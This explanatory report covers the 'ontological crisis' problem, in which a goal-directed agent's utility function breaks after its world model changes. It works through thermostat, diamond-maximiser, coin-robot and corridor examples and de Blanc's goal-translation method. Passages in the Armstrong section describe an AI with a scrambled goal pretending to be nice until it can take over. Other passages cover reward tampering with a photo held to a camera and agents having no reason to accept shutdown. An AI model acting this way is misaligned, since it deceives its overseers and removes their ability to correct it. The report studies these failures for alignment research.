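# The Ontological Crisis Problem for Goal-Directed Agents

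## How a goal depends on a model of the world

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new model of the world but its goal still refers to things in the old one. The subject belongs mainly to the theory of artificial intelligence, but people experience something similar. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God, finds that motives built on that faith no longer make sense, and has to work out again what to want. The difficulty is more literal for a machine that chooses its actions by calculation, because it needs a number rating each possible outcome, and a new model can leave it with no number or a wrong one.

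In this literature, an agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. When the agent is a machine, "believes" and "prefers" describe steps in a calculation, and the rest of this report applies whether or not the machine has a mind.

### A thermostat that calculates

A hypothetical thermostat can turn the heating on or leave it off, and it distinguishes three conditions the house might be in an hour from now: cold, comfortable or too hot. Each condition is a *state*, a complete way the world could be, according to the thermostat's world model. A *world model*, or *ontology*, is the set of things, properties and laws that an agent uses to describe the world and predict what its actions will do. With the heating on, the thermostat's model gives probabilities of 0.1 for cold, 0.7 for comfortable and 0.2 for too hot. With the heating off, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The manufacturer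 adds a *utility function*, a rule that gives each state a number: 0 for cold, 10 for comfortable and 4 for too hot.

The thermostat then takes the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

For each action a, the agent multiplies the probability of each state s given a by the utility of s, and adds up the results. Turning the heating on gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.8, and leaving it off gives 4, so the agent turns it on.

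*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If the utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for staying dry but encumbered and 10 for being dry and unencumbered, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. The sizes of the gaps therefore matter, and anyone who carries a goal over to a new model has to preserve them as well as the ranking. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every utility changes no decision.

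Now suppose the thermostat's model gains a fourth state, in which a faulty boiler has filled the house with fumes. The new model gives this state a probability of 0.05 if the heating is on (taken from "comfortable") and 0 if it is off. The expected utility of turning the heating on is now 7.3 + 0.05 × U(fumes), but the manufacturer never thought of this state and so gave it no utility. The heating should go on if U(fumes) is above −66 and stay off if it is below, so the formula gives no answer until somebody supplies a value. In general, U must have a value at every state the agent thinks possible, unless the state is equally probable whatever the agent does, in which case its term cancels out of the comparison.

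Programmers often fill gaps with zero, but choosing a utility for the fumes means choosing part of the goal. With the original utilities, the heating goes on if the fumes are given 0. The manufacturer could instead have written those utilities as 100, 110 and 104, which would have produced exactly the same behaviour before the fumes needed a utility. With 0 for the fumes, heating on would then score 102.3 against 104 for heating off, so the heating would stay off even though the old goal and the filler value are the same.

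### What a change of model can do to a goal

The problem takes its name from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), a short paper from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). Peter de Blanc considers an agent whose utility function assigns numbers to the states of one ontology, O₀, and which comes to regard another, O₁, as more accurate. The original goal may not be well defined in O₁, and the agent has to resolve this crisis before it can make plans. In de Blanc's example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. The agent then receives a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all.

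The *referent* of a term in a goal is the thing in the world that the term picks out. An agent's *hypothesis space* is the set of possibilities to which it can assign probability. *Ordinary updating* shifts probability among possibilities the agent could already describe, as when the thermostat learns that the house cools faster than it had estimated. This leaves the utility function intact, but three other changes may not. *Refinement* splits an old possibility in two ("comfortable" becomes "comfortable and dry" or "comfortable and damp"), *expansion* adds a new one (the fumes), and *replacement* drops the old terms for different ones (molecular speeds in place of temperature). A *translation* is a rule that turns a utility function over the old model into one over the new model; de Blanc proposed one and tried it on a toy corridor. A *resolution* is anything that settles the crisis, including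 a translation, giving up part of the goal, or going back to the reason for adopting it. *Goal retention* is an agent's tendency to keep its present goal from being changed. A *successor* is a later version of the agent, or a new agent that it builds to carry on its goal.

LessWrong's *ontology identification* describes a case in which a goal can go wrong in several ways. An imaginary programmer, who knows about atoms but not about nuclei, builds a machine to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is precisely defined as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine's model represents every carbon atom as a token with the code 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the 6-tokens bonded to exactly four other 6-tokens.

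Then the machine learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no 6-tokens that the counting rule could apply to, so U may have no value.

An obvious repair is to count nuclei with six protons instead, and another is to count nuclei with six protons and six neutrons. These rules disagree about carbon-14, which has six protons and eight neutrons. The old model had no neutrons, so nothing in the old goal favours either rule, and U has several candidate values. Learning more physics will not settle the choice, since the machine's model may already include every fact about carbon-14. LessWrong compares this to the question of whether chimpanzees count as persons, where the anatomy can be perfectly clear while how much to care is still open.

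The worst outcome is that U has a value that no longer tracks what the programmer meant. Suppose the programmer guarded against errors by making the count return 0 wherever it finds no 6-tokens. The evidence now leads the machine to assign a probability of 0.999 to worlds made of nuclei and 0.001 to worlds where carbon atoms are indivisible and something else explains the experiments. Every world made of nuclei contributes 0 to every action's expected utility, so the ranking of actions depends entirely on the other worlds. The machine calculates expected utility correctly, yet it works to increase the amount of diamond in worlds it considers almost certainly unreal.

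A missing value is usually noticed because the program stops or acts aimlessly, but a wrong value may go unnoticed until the damage is done. LessWrong therefore considers the danger greatest when an advanced system keeps using its old goals after its model of the world has changed.

### Why the model cannot simply stay fixed

A designer might avoid these problems by forbidding changes to the model, and for some agents that works. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that a chess program can have a complete model of its environment from the start, with a utility function defined directly in terms of that model. The physical world is too complex and changeable for this, and de Blanc considers an agent with a fixed ontology not very powerful. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, adds that the world looked Newtonian to physicists of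 earlier centuries, and that a machine meant to surpass its programmers' science cannot take their physics for granted. According to LessWrong, trouble will probably arise well before an agent discovers new physics, when it merely finds a more efficient way to represent the objects it already deals with.

Freezing the vocabulary would not protect the goal. If the diamond machine can consider only hypotheses made of classical atoms, it cannot conclude from quantum experiments that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation left to it is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the machine's sensors. Giving zero probability to worlds where atoms have nuclei leads to the same actions as giving all those worlds the same utility, so the frozen machine would still pursue diamond in the same unreal places.

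A goal may survive changes in physical theory if it is defined in terms of a higher-level model that those changes don't affect. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* largely supports this idea. It says that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs, and that this is why human values survive major changes in physics. It leaves open what happens to values when the high-level model itself changes. The levels do not match perfectly, and a contradiction between them sometimes means that the higher one needs revising.

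Could a designer do without a world model altogether? Machines trained by trial and error often have none that anybody put there. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this exit is closed to any agent that is good at a wide range of goals with many steps. Their setting is a tidy one. The world has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and a fixed probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. The agent receives goals from outside, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between two such sequences. Suppose that on every goal of up to n steps its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance possible. Then the agent's behaviour alone determines an estimate of each P, with an error of at most

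√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 with goals of up to 51 steps, and at most about 0.06 with goals of up to 201 steps.

The proof estimates P, the probability that an action has a certain result, from the agent's choices between goals. An observer offers the agent two goals, both of which require it to try the same action in the same state 100 times. The first is achieved if the result follows at most r times, the second if it follows more than r times. A competent agent pursues the likelier goal, so its choice switches at some point as the observer raises r from 0. If it switches at around 30, P is about 0.3. In a test on a random world with 20 states and five actions, the average error in these estimates fell at the predicted rate as the goals got longer, even though the agents failed some goals completely. *General Agents Contain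 World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that randomise and to worlds that are partly hidden. But Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can recover nothing about P from the behaviour of agents concerned only with the next state. A simple wall thermostat, which closes a switch when the air cools, needs no model of the house.

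The theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a model of the world, but not that the agent plans with that model. It also does not show that a trained system stores a goal in the terms of its model, or stores a goal at all. The experimenter supplies the goals and states them in terms of the world's true states, so goal and world share a vocabulary by construction and no ontological crisis can occur. Greater competence does require more accurate probabilities, but ordinary updating can supply those. The claim that the vocabulary must also change rests on the argument from the history of science.

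### Goals about the agent's own inputs

One design avoids the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs rather than the world. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no computer could run exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the upper bound on one measure of intelligence. As Hutter describes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI takes an action in each cycle, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. To choose each action, it considers every program that could have produced its inputs so far and weights each by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total future reward.

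The programs AIXI uses to model the world can describe it in any terms, including atoms, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of. Each program still has to output rewards, and AIXI's utility is the sum of those rewards, so its goal doesn't need to be translated when its model of physics changes. In de Blanc's terms, the set of possible input sequences is one part of the ontology that does not change.

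Even so, a value can still be missing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI from rewards to utility functions over whole histories of actions and inputs. Some of the programs that predict these histories stop producing output at some point, so the utility function also needs a value for histories that break off. On one interpretation, the agent dies when the output stops, and the usual formula in effect counts every later reward as zero. As with the thermostat, this arbitrary zero affects what the agent does. Earlier work cited in the paper found that agents whose rewards are all negative become suicidal.

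De Blanc rejects goals over inputs for a different reason. People who build an agent care about the changes it makes to its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and it comes from an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. In an example from Soares, an agent rewarded for smiling faces on its video feed can put a photograph in front of the camera. De Blanc prefers to write the desired changes into the utility function itself.

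Every agent must ultimately decide on the basis of its inputs, so its goal can be written as a function of them, and Hibbard writes one. His agent infers a model from its history of actions and observations. The utility of that history is the probability-weighted average utility of what the model implies has been happening unseen. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs, who are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. But the function depends on a model that did not exist when the designer wrote the goal. The designer can only supply specifications, such as a name, a description or some pictures, for the agent to match against the structures it learns. Hibbard writes that if nothing in the learned model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

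## A coin-collecting robot that is given particle physics

In a December 2012 LessWrong post, Wei Dai described a simple case of an agent whose goal refers to things that its new model lacks. A robot's job is to find and collect spare change around its owner's house. Its original world model consists of everyday objects that obey roughly high-school physics, plus people and pets with a rudimentary psychology. Its utility function takes a list of these objects, with properties such as shape and colour, and returns a number.

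Then a prankster replaces the model with modern particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects as input, but now it receives particles. It raises a domain error, which means it has no rule for that input, and the error crashes the software that controls the robot.

People who learn that coins consist of particles still pick up coins. Wei Dai thought this was because they never really replace their everyday model of the world. They keep it, along with the desires that refer to it, and consult physics only for particular predictions. The robot cannot do the same, because the prankster replaced its everyday model. Dai doubted that a principled resolution must exist, even for people.

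A robot that crashes does no harm, but crashing is only one of the things a program can do with a broken goal. Such an agent won't necessarily sit idle, although de Blanc's account, in which an agent can't plan until the crisis is resolved, might suggest that it would.

### What is left when the coins disappear

Suppose the robot plans an hour ahead with the utility function

U = 10C + 0.1B − 0.01E

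where C is the number of coins in its tray at the end of the hour, B is the battery charge in per cent, and E is the energy it has used, in watt-hours. One coin is worth as much as a full battery. The designer meant the last two terms to settle details, such as which route to take.

| Action | C (expected) | B | E | U | U if the coin term is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the living room | 3 | 60 | 40 | 35.6 | 5.6 |
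| Wait on the charger | 0 | 100 | 2 | 9.98 | 9.98 |
| Stand still | 0 | 79 | 2 | 7.88 | 7.88 |

With a working coin count, the robot searches whenever it expects to find more than about 0.44 coins. If the programmer wrote the counter to return 0 when it finds no objects labelled "coin", the count is always 0 in the particle model, which has no such objects. The robot therefore drives to its charger and stays there.

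The battery and energy terms remain defined because the robot reads both quantities from gauges in its own body. Any model that predicts the robot's inputs has to predict those readings, however it describes the world. AIXI's rewards remain defined after a change of physics for the same reason.

The robot's counter fails in every state, so which number it returns doesn't affect the robot's choice. If it returned 7 everywhere instead of 0, each action would gain 70 points and the robot would still choose the charger. The filler value did affect the thermostat's choice, because the thermostat lacked a utility for only one state.

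One good effect of the minor terms is that they stop the robot from behaving like the diamond machine, which worked for worlds it considered almost certainly unreal. Let p be the probability the robot still gives to the household model. Searching is then worth an extra 30p in coins, but the charger leads by 4.38 on the other two terms, so the robot stays put unless p is above about 0.15. The diamond machine had no other terms, so any probability above zero was enough to make it act.

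Machines that learn by trial and error also get stuck on minor reward terms when the main reward is merely hard to find. In a standard test called the continuous mountain car, an underpowered car starts in a valley and has to gain momentum on one hill to reach the target on top of the other. De Froissard de Broissia and Sigaud (2016), in *Actor-critic versus direct policy search*, used a version that gives 100 points for reaching the target and subtracts 0.1 × a² at each step for an acceleration a between −1 and 1. A car that never reaches the target does best by not moving, because it then loses no points. According to Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, the documentation for a public version of the test, a learner that doesn't reach the target soon enough will settle on staying still and never find it.

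Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, measured how often this happens, running 1,000 trials of each method. A standard algorithm, which shifts its behaviour towards whatever has earned more reward, reached the target within 50,000 steps in only 22% of trials when it explored by varying its actions at random, and in 42% when the random variation was in its neural network. A method that ignored the reward while exploring needed fewer than 4,000 steps on average, even with the same kind of network. So the target was easy to find, and Colas and colleagues conclude that the energy penalty had been pushing the standard learners in the wrong direction.

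This was not an ontological crisis, since the car's goal was well defined. But it does support one step in the robot's story: when the main term makes no difference between the options an agent is considering, a small penalty can decide what it does. Designers still have to guard against this. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026), which trains a robot with wheels and propellers to climb steps, warns that rewards for good posture can favour standing still. A robot that is rewarded at every time step may also linger near its goal, because arriving ends the episode and stops the rewards. The designers added a reward for arriving.

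### Errors and near matches

If the coin counter raises an error instead of returning 0, the result depends on the surrounding code. When nothing catches the error, the planning program stops, as in Wei Dai's version. The wheels may keep turning, however, because a motor controller that holds its last command until it gets a new one will drive the robot into a wall. Another programmer might make the robot repeat its last plan whenever planning fails, which is a sensible way to handle a brief glitch, but after the prank the robot would search the living room until its battery ran out.

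An unhandled error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Software in the two units that measured its position and motion tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, and the number was too big. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. According to the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), both units failed at the same time. The main computer then read the output of a failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation from course that did not exist. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) records that the rocket was about 3,700 metres up when it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The rocket had no utility function, but a machine that has one could also fail this way, when an error stops one component and another, still working as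 designed, acts vigorously on the faulty output.

A third programmer might tell the counter to fall back on the nearest match. The robot now looks for arrangements of particles that resemble its stored description of a coin as small, round, flat and metallic in colour. The household model listed coins as a separate kind of object, and these features only helped the robot to recognise them, but now the features are the whole definition. If a bottle cap counts as 0.6 of a coin, a kitchen drawer with 40 caps in it is worth 240 points, while the three coins in the living room are worth 30. A page of photographs from a coin dealer's catalogue could be worth even more if the match depends only on shape and colour.

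### Armstrong's five severities

In October 2011, Stuart Armstrong asked how bad an ontological crisis could be for an AI if methods such as de Blanc's failed to translate its goal. He distinguished five outcomes and rated the danger of each. The table applies these outcomes to the coin robot.

| Effect of the crisis | What it could mean for the robot | Armstrong's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can no longer understand the world | It cannot predict what turning its wheels will do | No danger |
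| The goal is completely scrambled, and the agent cannot influence its value | Utility depends on the exact position of every air molecule | Low |
| The goal is completely scrambled, but the agent can influence its value | It wants as much dust as possible in the tray | Very high |
| The old goal survives with a lot of noise added | It wants coins, but wants wedding rings more | Maximal |
| The old goal survives with a little noise added | It wants coins, but counts foreign ones double | High |

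Armstrong thought it very unlikely that an agent would find the world incomprehensible. An AI will usually arrive at a new model through its own observations and deductions, so it should be able to use the model it arrives at. (Wei Dai's robot got its model from a prankster, and has no such assurance.)

The agent cannot influence its goal if utility varies chaotically with the positions of molecules. Suppose states that look identical at human scale, and differ only in those positions, have utilities scattered over the whole range. The agent can move furniture but cannot choose where each molecule goes, so every action has about the same expected utility. Armstrong expected such an agent to become catatonic.

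Humans would call the added preferences noise, but they are as much a part of the agent's goal as the original ones. Suppose that after the crisis a coin is still worth 10 points to the robot, but a wedding ring is worth 60. The owners wear their rings, so for weeks the robot brings in coins as before. Its behavior changes only when someone takes off a ring to wash the dishes. Inspecting the tray every day would not have exposed the change, because the old and new goals lead to the same actions until a ring is within reach. Armstrong was concerned with an AI that has human values as its goal and the power to reshape the world. Because human values are complex, he expected an AI with a distorted version of them to be unfriendly. This is likely even with only a little noise, but safety precautions written into the utility function may keep working.

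Armstrong rates the scrambled goal as less dangerous than the noisy one only because people might notice how bizarre it is. Yet Armstrong also expected an AI with a scrambled goal to gather power and pretend to be nice until it could take over. A commenter under the post objected that any AI of about human ability would see that keeping its onlookers happy helps with almost any goal, so a scrambled goal would probably be as dangerous as a subtly altered one. If such an AI would hide its goal, watching its behaviour won't reveal that the goal is scrambled, and someone would have to examine the goal itself. Armstrong's order is more convincing for a robot too simple to consider its owner's reaction, which would fill the tray with dust from the start. The commenter also doubted that the typology described realistic systems, partly because an agent whose starting probabilities and goal share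 one vocabulary would never abandon that vocabulary.

### Whether a broken agent does nothing

Armstrong's two mildest ratings assume that the agent will be inert, but there is now some evidence that agents that misunderstand the world can keep acting. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, gave language-model agents long tasks in which the true state of the world was known to the researchers at every step. They varied, among other things, how much the agents had to keep track of, how many steps the task took and how often the state changed. The agents succeeded consistently on the easier settings and failed consistently on the harder ones, with a narrow band in between where success dropped sharply. Traces of individual runs showed that an agent lost track of the true state before it began to choose invalid actions, so for a while it kept making valid moves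 based on a false picture of the world. This is a milder problem than the one Armstrong had in mind, because the agents still understood the concepts that described their world and had only lost track of its current state.

The commenter who raised the problem of pretending also doubted that an agent would be passive just because its goal was very hard to influence. The agent might act for the sake of unlikely worlds where influence is easier, or gather resources to find out whether it has any influence. It might also do apparently random and probably destructive things for a tiny gain in the probability of achieving its goal. The diamond machine also ranked its actions by the few worlds in which they made a difference.

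One reply was that Armstrong had meant a goal that is impossible to influence, not just very difficult, and that an action that helps in one unlikely world would do harm in another. If the agent's choice is certain to make no difference, all actions do tie. They also tie if every world where an action helps is matched by an equally probable world where it does equal harm. But this second tie lasts only while the agent cannot tell which of these worlds it is in, so the agent has a reason to investigate. A penalty on activity would weaken that reason. The coin robot prefers the charger to searching by 4.38 points, so it would not start a search with the same penalty if the expected gain were less than 4.38 points.

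A robot that is indifferent between all its actions will not necessarily stand still, because it has no more reason to stay where it is than to move. Its behaviour depends on how its program breaks ties. If the program picks the first action on its list, and that action is "drive forward", the robot will drive forward for ever.

Another commenter thought Armstrong was picturing the AI as a confused human who spins round and falls over. The commenter argued that a complex AI contains parts with limited aims of their own, which may keep working when the main goal fails. In the commenter's example, an AI has built itself a memory manager, which does some planning but normally serves the AI's overall preferences. When those preferences no longer favour any option, the memory manager is the only part that still favours some actions over others. Another routine, which rewrites and improves the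 AI's code, keeps running and now follows the memory manager's preferences, so the AI becomes an agent whose purpose is managing memory.

The commenter admitted that this example was rough, but the coin robot could fail in a similar way. Suppose it has a mapping module that requests a visit to any room the robot has not seen recently. The planner used to reject most of these requests because looking for coins scored higher. If the planner stops returning scores, and the control software grants every request that nothing outranks, the robot will spend its days competently touring the house, including rooms where its owner never wanted it. This can happen only if the module can choose between actions on its own and get them carried out. Ariane's main computer could do both, and it kept steering after its source of information had failed.

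### Shutting down has to be part of the design

The safest thing a robot with a broken goal could do is switch itself off, but the commenter with the memory manager pointed out that it would have no reason to. Before the crisis, the robot would judge shutdown by the coins it would fail to collect. Afterwards, if its goal no longer ranks anything, it does not rank shutdown above the alternatives. The designer therefore has to make shutdown the preferred response in advance. But if the utility function simply rewards quietness and harmlessness, the robot has a new goal to maximise, and a powerful enough machine might try to make the whole universe quiet and harmless.

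In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents not to resist being shut down. The agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would prefer three coins in one hour to two coins in one hour, but would have no preference between three coins in one hour and five coins in two hours. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any given length of time. He argues that this keeps it from resisting shutdown while leaving it useful. If the owner found the bottle caps, they could then shut the robot down, but it still would not stop by itself.

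A safeguard may also depend on the same vocabulary as the goal. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an AI that asks its programmers for help when it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. If the AI defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may not find anyone to ask.

A separate device can avoid that difficulty. ESA reports that Ariane's self-destruct system correctly went off when the electrical links between the boosters and the core stage broke. It needed no information about where the rocket was or what the main computer was doing. The coin robot could have a switch that cuts power to the motors whenever the planner fails to return a number. That would stop a robot whose coin counter raises an error. But if the counter returns 0 everywhere, or counts bottle caps as coins, the planner still returns numbers,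 so the switch would not cut the power.

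## Translating a goal to a corridor with one more room

The programmer who made the coin counter accept the nearest match translated the robot's goal by appearance, and the robot accepted bottle caps. De Blanc proposed translating by behaviour instead, so that each state in the new model takes the utility of the old state that responds most like it when the agent acts. He works through one numerical example, a corridor small enough to check by hand.

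### Two models of one corridor

The agent starts out believing that the corridor has four places in a row. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor gives one of three signals: left end, right end or neither. The goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 in the other three places.

The places are *hidden states*, which the agent does not observe directly and has to infer from its signals and its own moves. At either end, a single signal is enough to identify the place. Both places between the ends give the signal "neither", so the agent can tell them apart only by keeping track of how it got there. A model of this kind consists of one table for each action, with the probability of getting from each hidden state to each other one, and one table with the probability of each signal in each state. In the corridor, every entry is 0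 or 1.

Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc does not say how, but three steps would be enough. If the agent walks right from the left end, the old model predicts the signal "right end" after the third step, and the sensor gives "neither". Ordinary updating cannot absorb this, because the old model gave that signal no chance at all. The agent adopts a model with five places, three of them with the signal "neither", and none of the five has a utility yet. (Below, old 1 to old 4 are the places in the first model and new 1 to new 5 those in the second, counting from the left.)

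De Blanc found it most plausible that the agent should now stand at the right end of the longer corridor. It might conceivably stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it expected. Any other answer seemed counterintuitive to him.

### A map that runs from new to old

The translation needs a map, φ, which runs backwards, from the new places to the old ones. The utilities belong to the old places, so each new place has to look its value up there. The map is probabilistic: it gives each new place x a set of probabilities over the old places s, and the new utility is the average

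U′(x) = Σₛ φ(s | x) × U(s)

which is what U(φ(x)) means when φ is probabilistic. These probabilities have nothing to do with doubt about where the agent is. It may know for certain that it is in new 3. They express how far new 3 counts as old 2 and how far as old 3.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming or reordering the places makes no difference. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under different names, φ should match each state to its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to such a matching. De Blanc includes the second requirement as a special case of the third, although an agent has no need to swap a model for an identical one. The argument for the third is that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the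 other model.

That argument is weaker than it looks. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start *Natural Latents* with a point they credit to the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have radically different internal structures. They also think that in practice people and neural networks largely converge on similar concepts. Corridors of four and five places are certainly similar, but a classical and a quantum model of a gas may not be, and the third requirement gives no guidance for models that are very different.

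### What the search minimises

To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from old places to new ones. (The paper writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) The two maps together let either model stand in for the other. Take a place in the new corridor, use φ to turn it into old places, let the old model predict the result of a step, and use ψ to turn the prediction back into new places. The outcome should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about the sensor. The search therefore looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

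Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ are the old and new tables for action a, and A₀ and A₁ are the old and new tables of signals. (The printed formula has an extra factor in both sensor terms that does not fit the sizes of the matrices. De Blanc's text compares A₁ with A₀φ, as above.)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), a standard measure of how badly the probabilities q predict outcomes that follow the probabilities p. De Blanc sums it over the starting places. Since every move in the corridor has one certain result, each starting place contributes −log q, where q is the probability that the translated prediction gives to the true result. This term is zero when the prediction gives the true result probability 1, and infinite when it gives it probability 0.

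Computer scientists call this kind of mutual simulation *bisimulation*. They often apply it to Markov decision processes, which are models with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. According to *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020), two states in such a process match only if both their rewards and their transitions agree. De Blanc cannot require matching rewards, because the new model has none until φ supplies them. So φ does not depend on the goal.

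The search itself is simple hill-climbing. It starts from random numbers, changes them a little at a time and keeps the changes that improve the score. It can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a quite different map would do better, and de Blanc's program found several of these. The published map is the best of 10 runs:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
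| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

New 1 and new 5 match old 1 and old 4, new 2 and new 4 match old 2 and old 3, and new 3 is split almost evenly between old 2 and old 3. With the original goal, U′ is 1 at new 5 and 0 everywhere else, so the agent walks to the right end, as de Blanc hoped.

De Blanc remarks that translating a place to the other corridor and back nearly recovers it. That is true of the end places and a reasonable description of most of the others. But an agent that starts in new 3 returns to new 3 with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to end up in either of the neighbouring places. The maps can also predict the wrong result for a step. A step right from new 2 leads to new 3. Through the maps, new 2 becomes old 2, the step leads to old 3, and ψ turns old 3 into new 4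 with a probability of 0.715 and new 3 with only 0.283, so even the best map found favours the wrong place. Some error is unavoidable, since a step right can end in four different places in the new corridor and only three in the old.

### Standing in the third place

The right end is easy to translate because it is the only place in either corridor where the sensor signals "right end". The sensor terms alone therefore push φ to match new 5 with old 4. A programmer could have got the same behaviour without a map by writing the goal as "receive the signal for the right end".

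Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third place, so that U was 1 at old 3 and 0 elsewhere. The translated utilities are then 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, the third row of the table. The agent goes to new 4 and values new 3 about half as much.

Whether this translation is correct depends on which end the programmer was counting from. Old 3 was both the third place from the left and the second from the right. In a corridor of five, those are new 3 and new 4, so the map has in effect counted from the right. If the goal had been to stand in old 2, the utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0, and the agent would go to new 2, which is a count from the left. The map in effect counts from whichever end is nearer. For a programmer who always counted from the left, it would translate old 2 correctly but put old 3 one place too far to the right.

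The agent's past doesn't settle the question either, because "old 3" referred to two different rooms, depending on the agent's route. Before the discovery, if the agent took two steps right from the left end, it believed it was in old 3 but was actually in new 3. If it took one step left from the right end, it also believed it was in old 3 but was actually in new 4.

The reason for the goal could settle which place is correct. If the programmer chose the third place because it had a socket two steps from the front door, the agent should go to new 3. If the programmer wanted the agent near the right end without blocking it, new 4 is correct. The tables of moves and signals don't contain this reason, so a better search would not find it. A low score would not indicate that the search had found the right place either, because the score measures how well the models predict each other and does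 not take the goal into account.

The value 0.496 also depends on the measure of error. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion opened by jimrandomh, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when its two arguments are swapped. With the arguments swapped, the error is infinite whenever a translated prediction gives any probability to something that cannot happen. No pair of maps for the corridor can get every move exactly right, so every pair would have infinite error and the search could not rank them.

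A simpler measure would be the average probability that the translated predictions give to the true result. There are 18 moves to predict, two from each of nine places, and de Blanc's maps average about 0.745. Suppose instead that φ counts new 3 wholly as old 3, and ψ sends old 3 back to new 3 and matches the other old places in the obvious way. These maps give the true result probability 1 for 14 of the moves and 0 for the other four, for an average of 0.778. That is better than de Blanc's maps, though on de Blanc's own measure the score is infinite. This φ translates the goal of standing in the third place to 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, so the agent values new 3 and new 4 equally. The mirror image of this map, which counts new 3 wholly as old 2, scores the same and gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

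All three maps agree about the right end, so de Blanc's example could not have shown the difference. Another commenter in the 2011 discussion thought the search for an algorithm was premature, because choosing an ontology and a way to upgrade it raises so many hard philosophical problems. The third place partly supports this view. The algorithm runs, but somebody has to choose the measure of error, and for this goal that choice partly determines what the agent will want.

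### Ways to check a translation

*Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Li, 2026) studies matrices that map one decision model to another, and derives linear inequalities for checking whether a candidate matrix is a valid map of this kind. De Blanc's search has no such check, only the lowest score in 10 runs. But a check like this would not settle the dispute between new 3 and new 4, because it concerns the structure of the two models, and that structure is the source of the dispute.

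Wentworth and Lorell ask when a term in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. They imagine two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable has to account for everything that separate observations have in common, as a die's bias does for many rolls. The first agent's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's, whatever that is, if and only if the first agent's variable can be worked out from any single observation. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph meets this condition, since any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it.

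The theorem does not apply directly to the corridors, because the two models predict different sensor readings after three steps, but it does suggest why one goal was easy and the other hard. An agent that looks twice from the right end gets the signal "right end" both times, and either look would be enough to identify the room, whereas from old 3 it gets "neither" both times, as it would from old 2.

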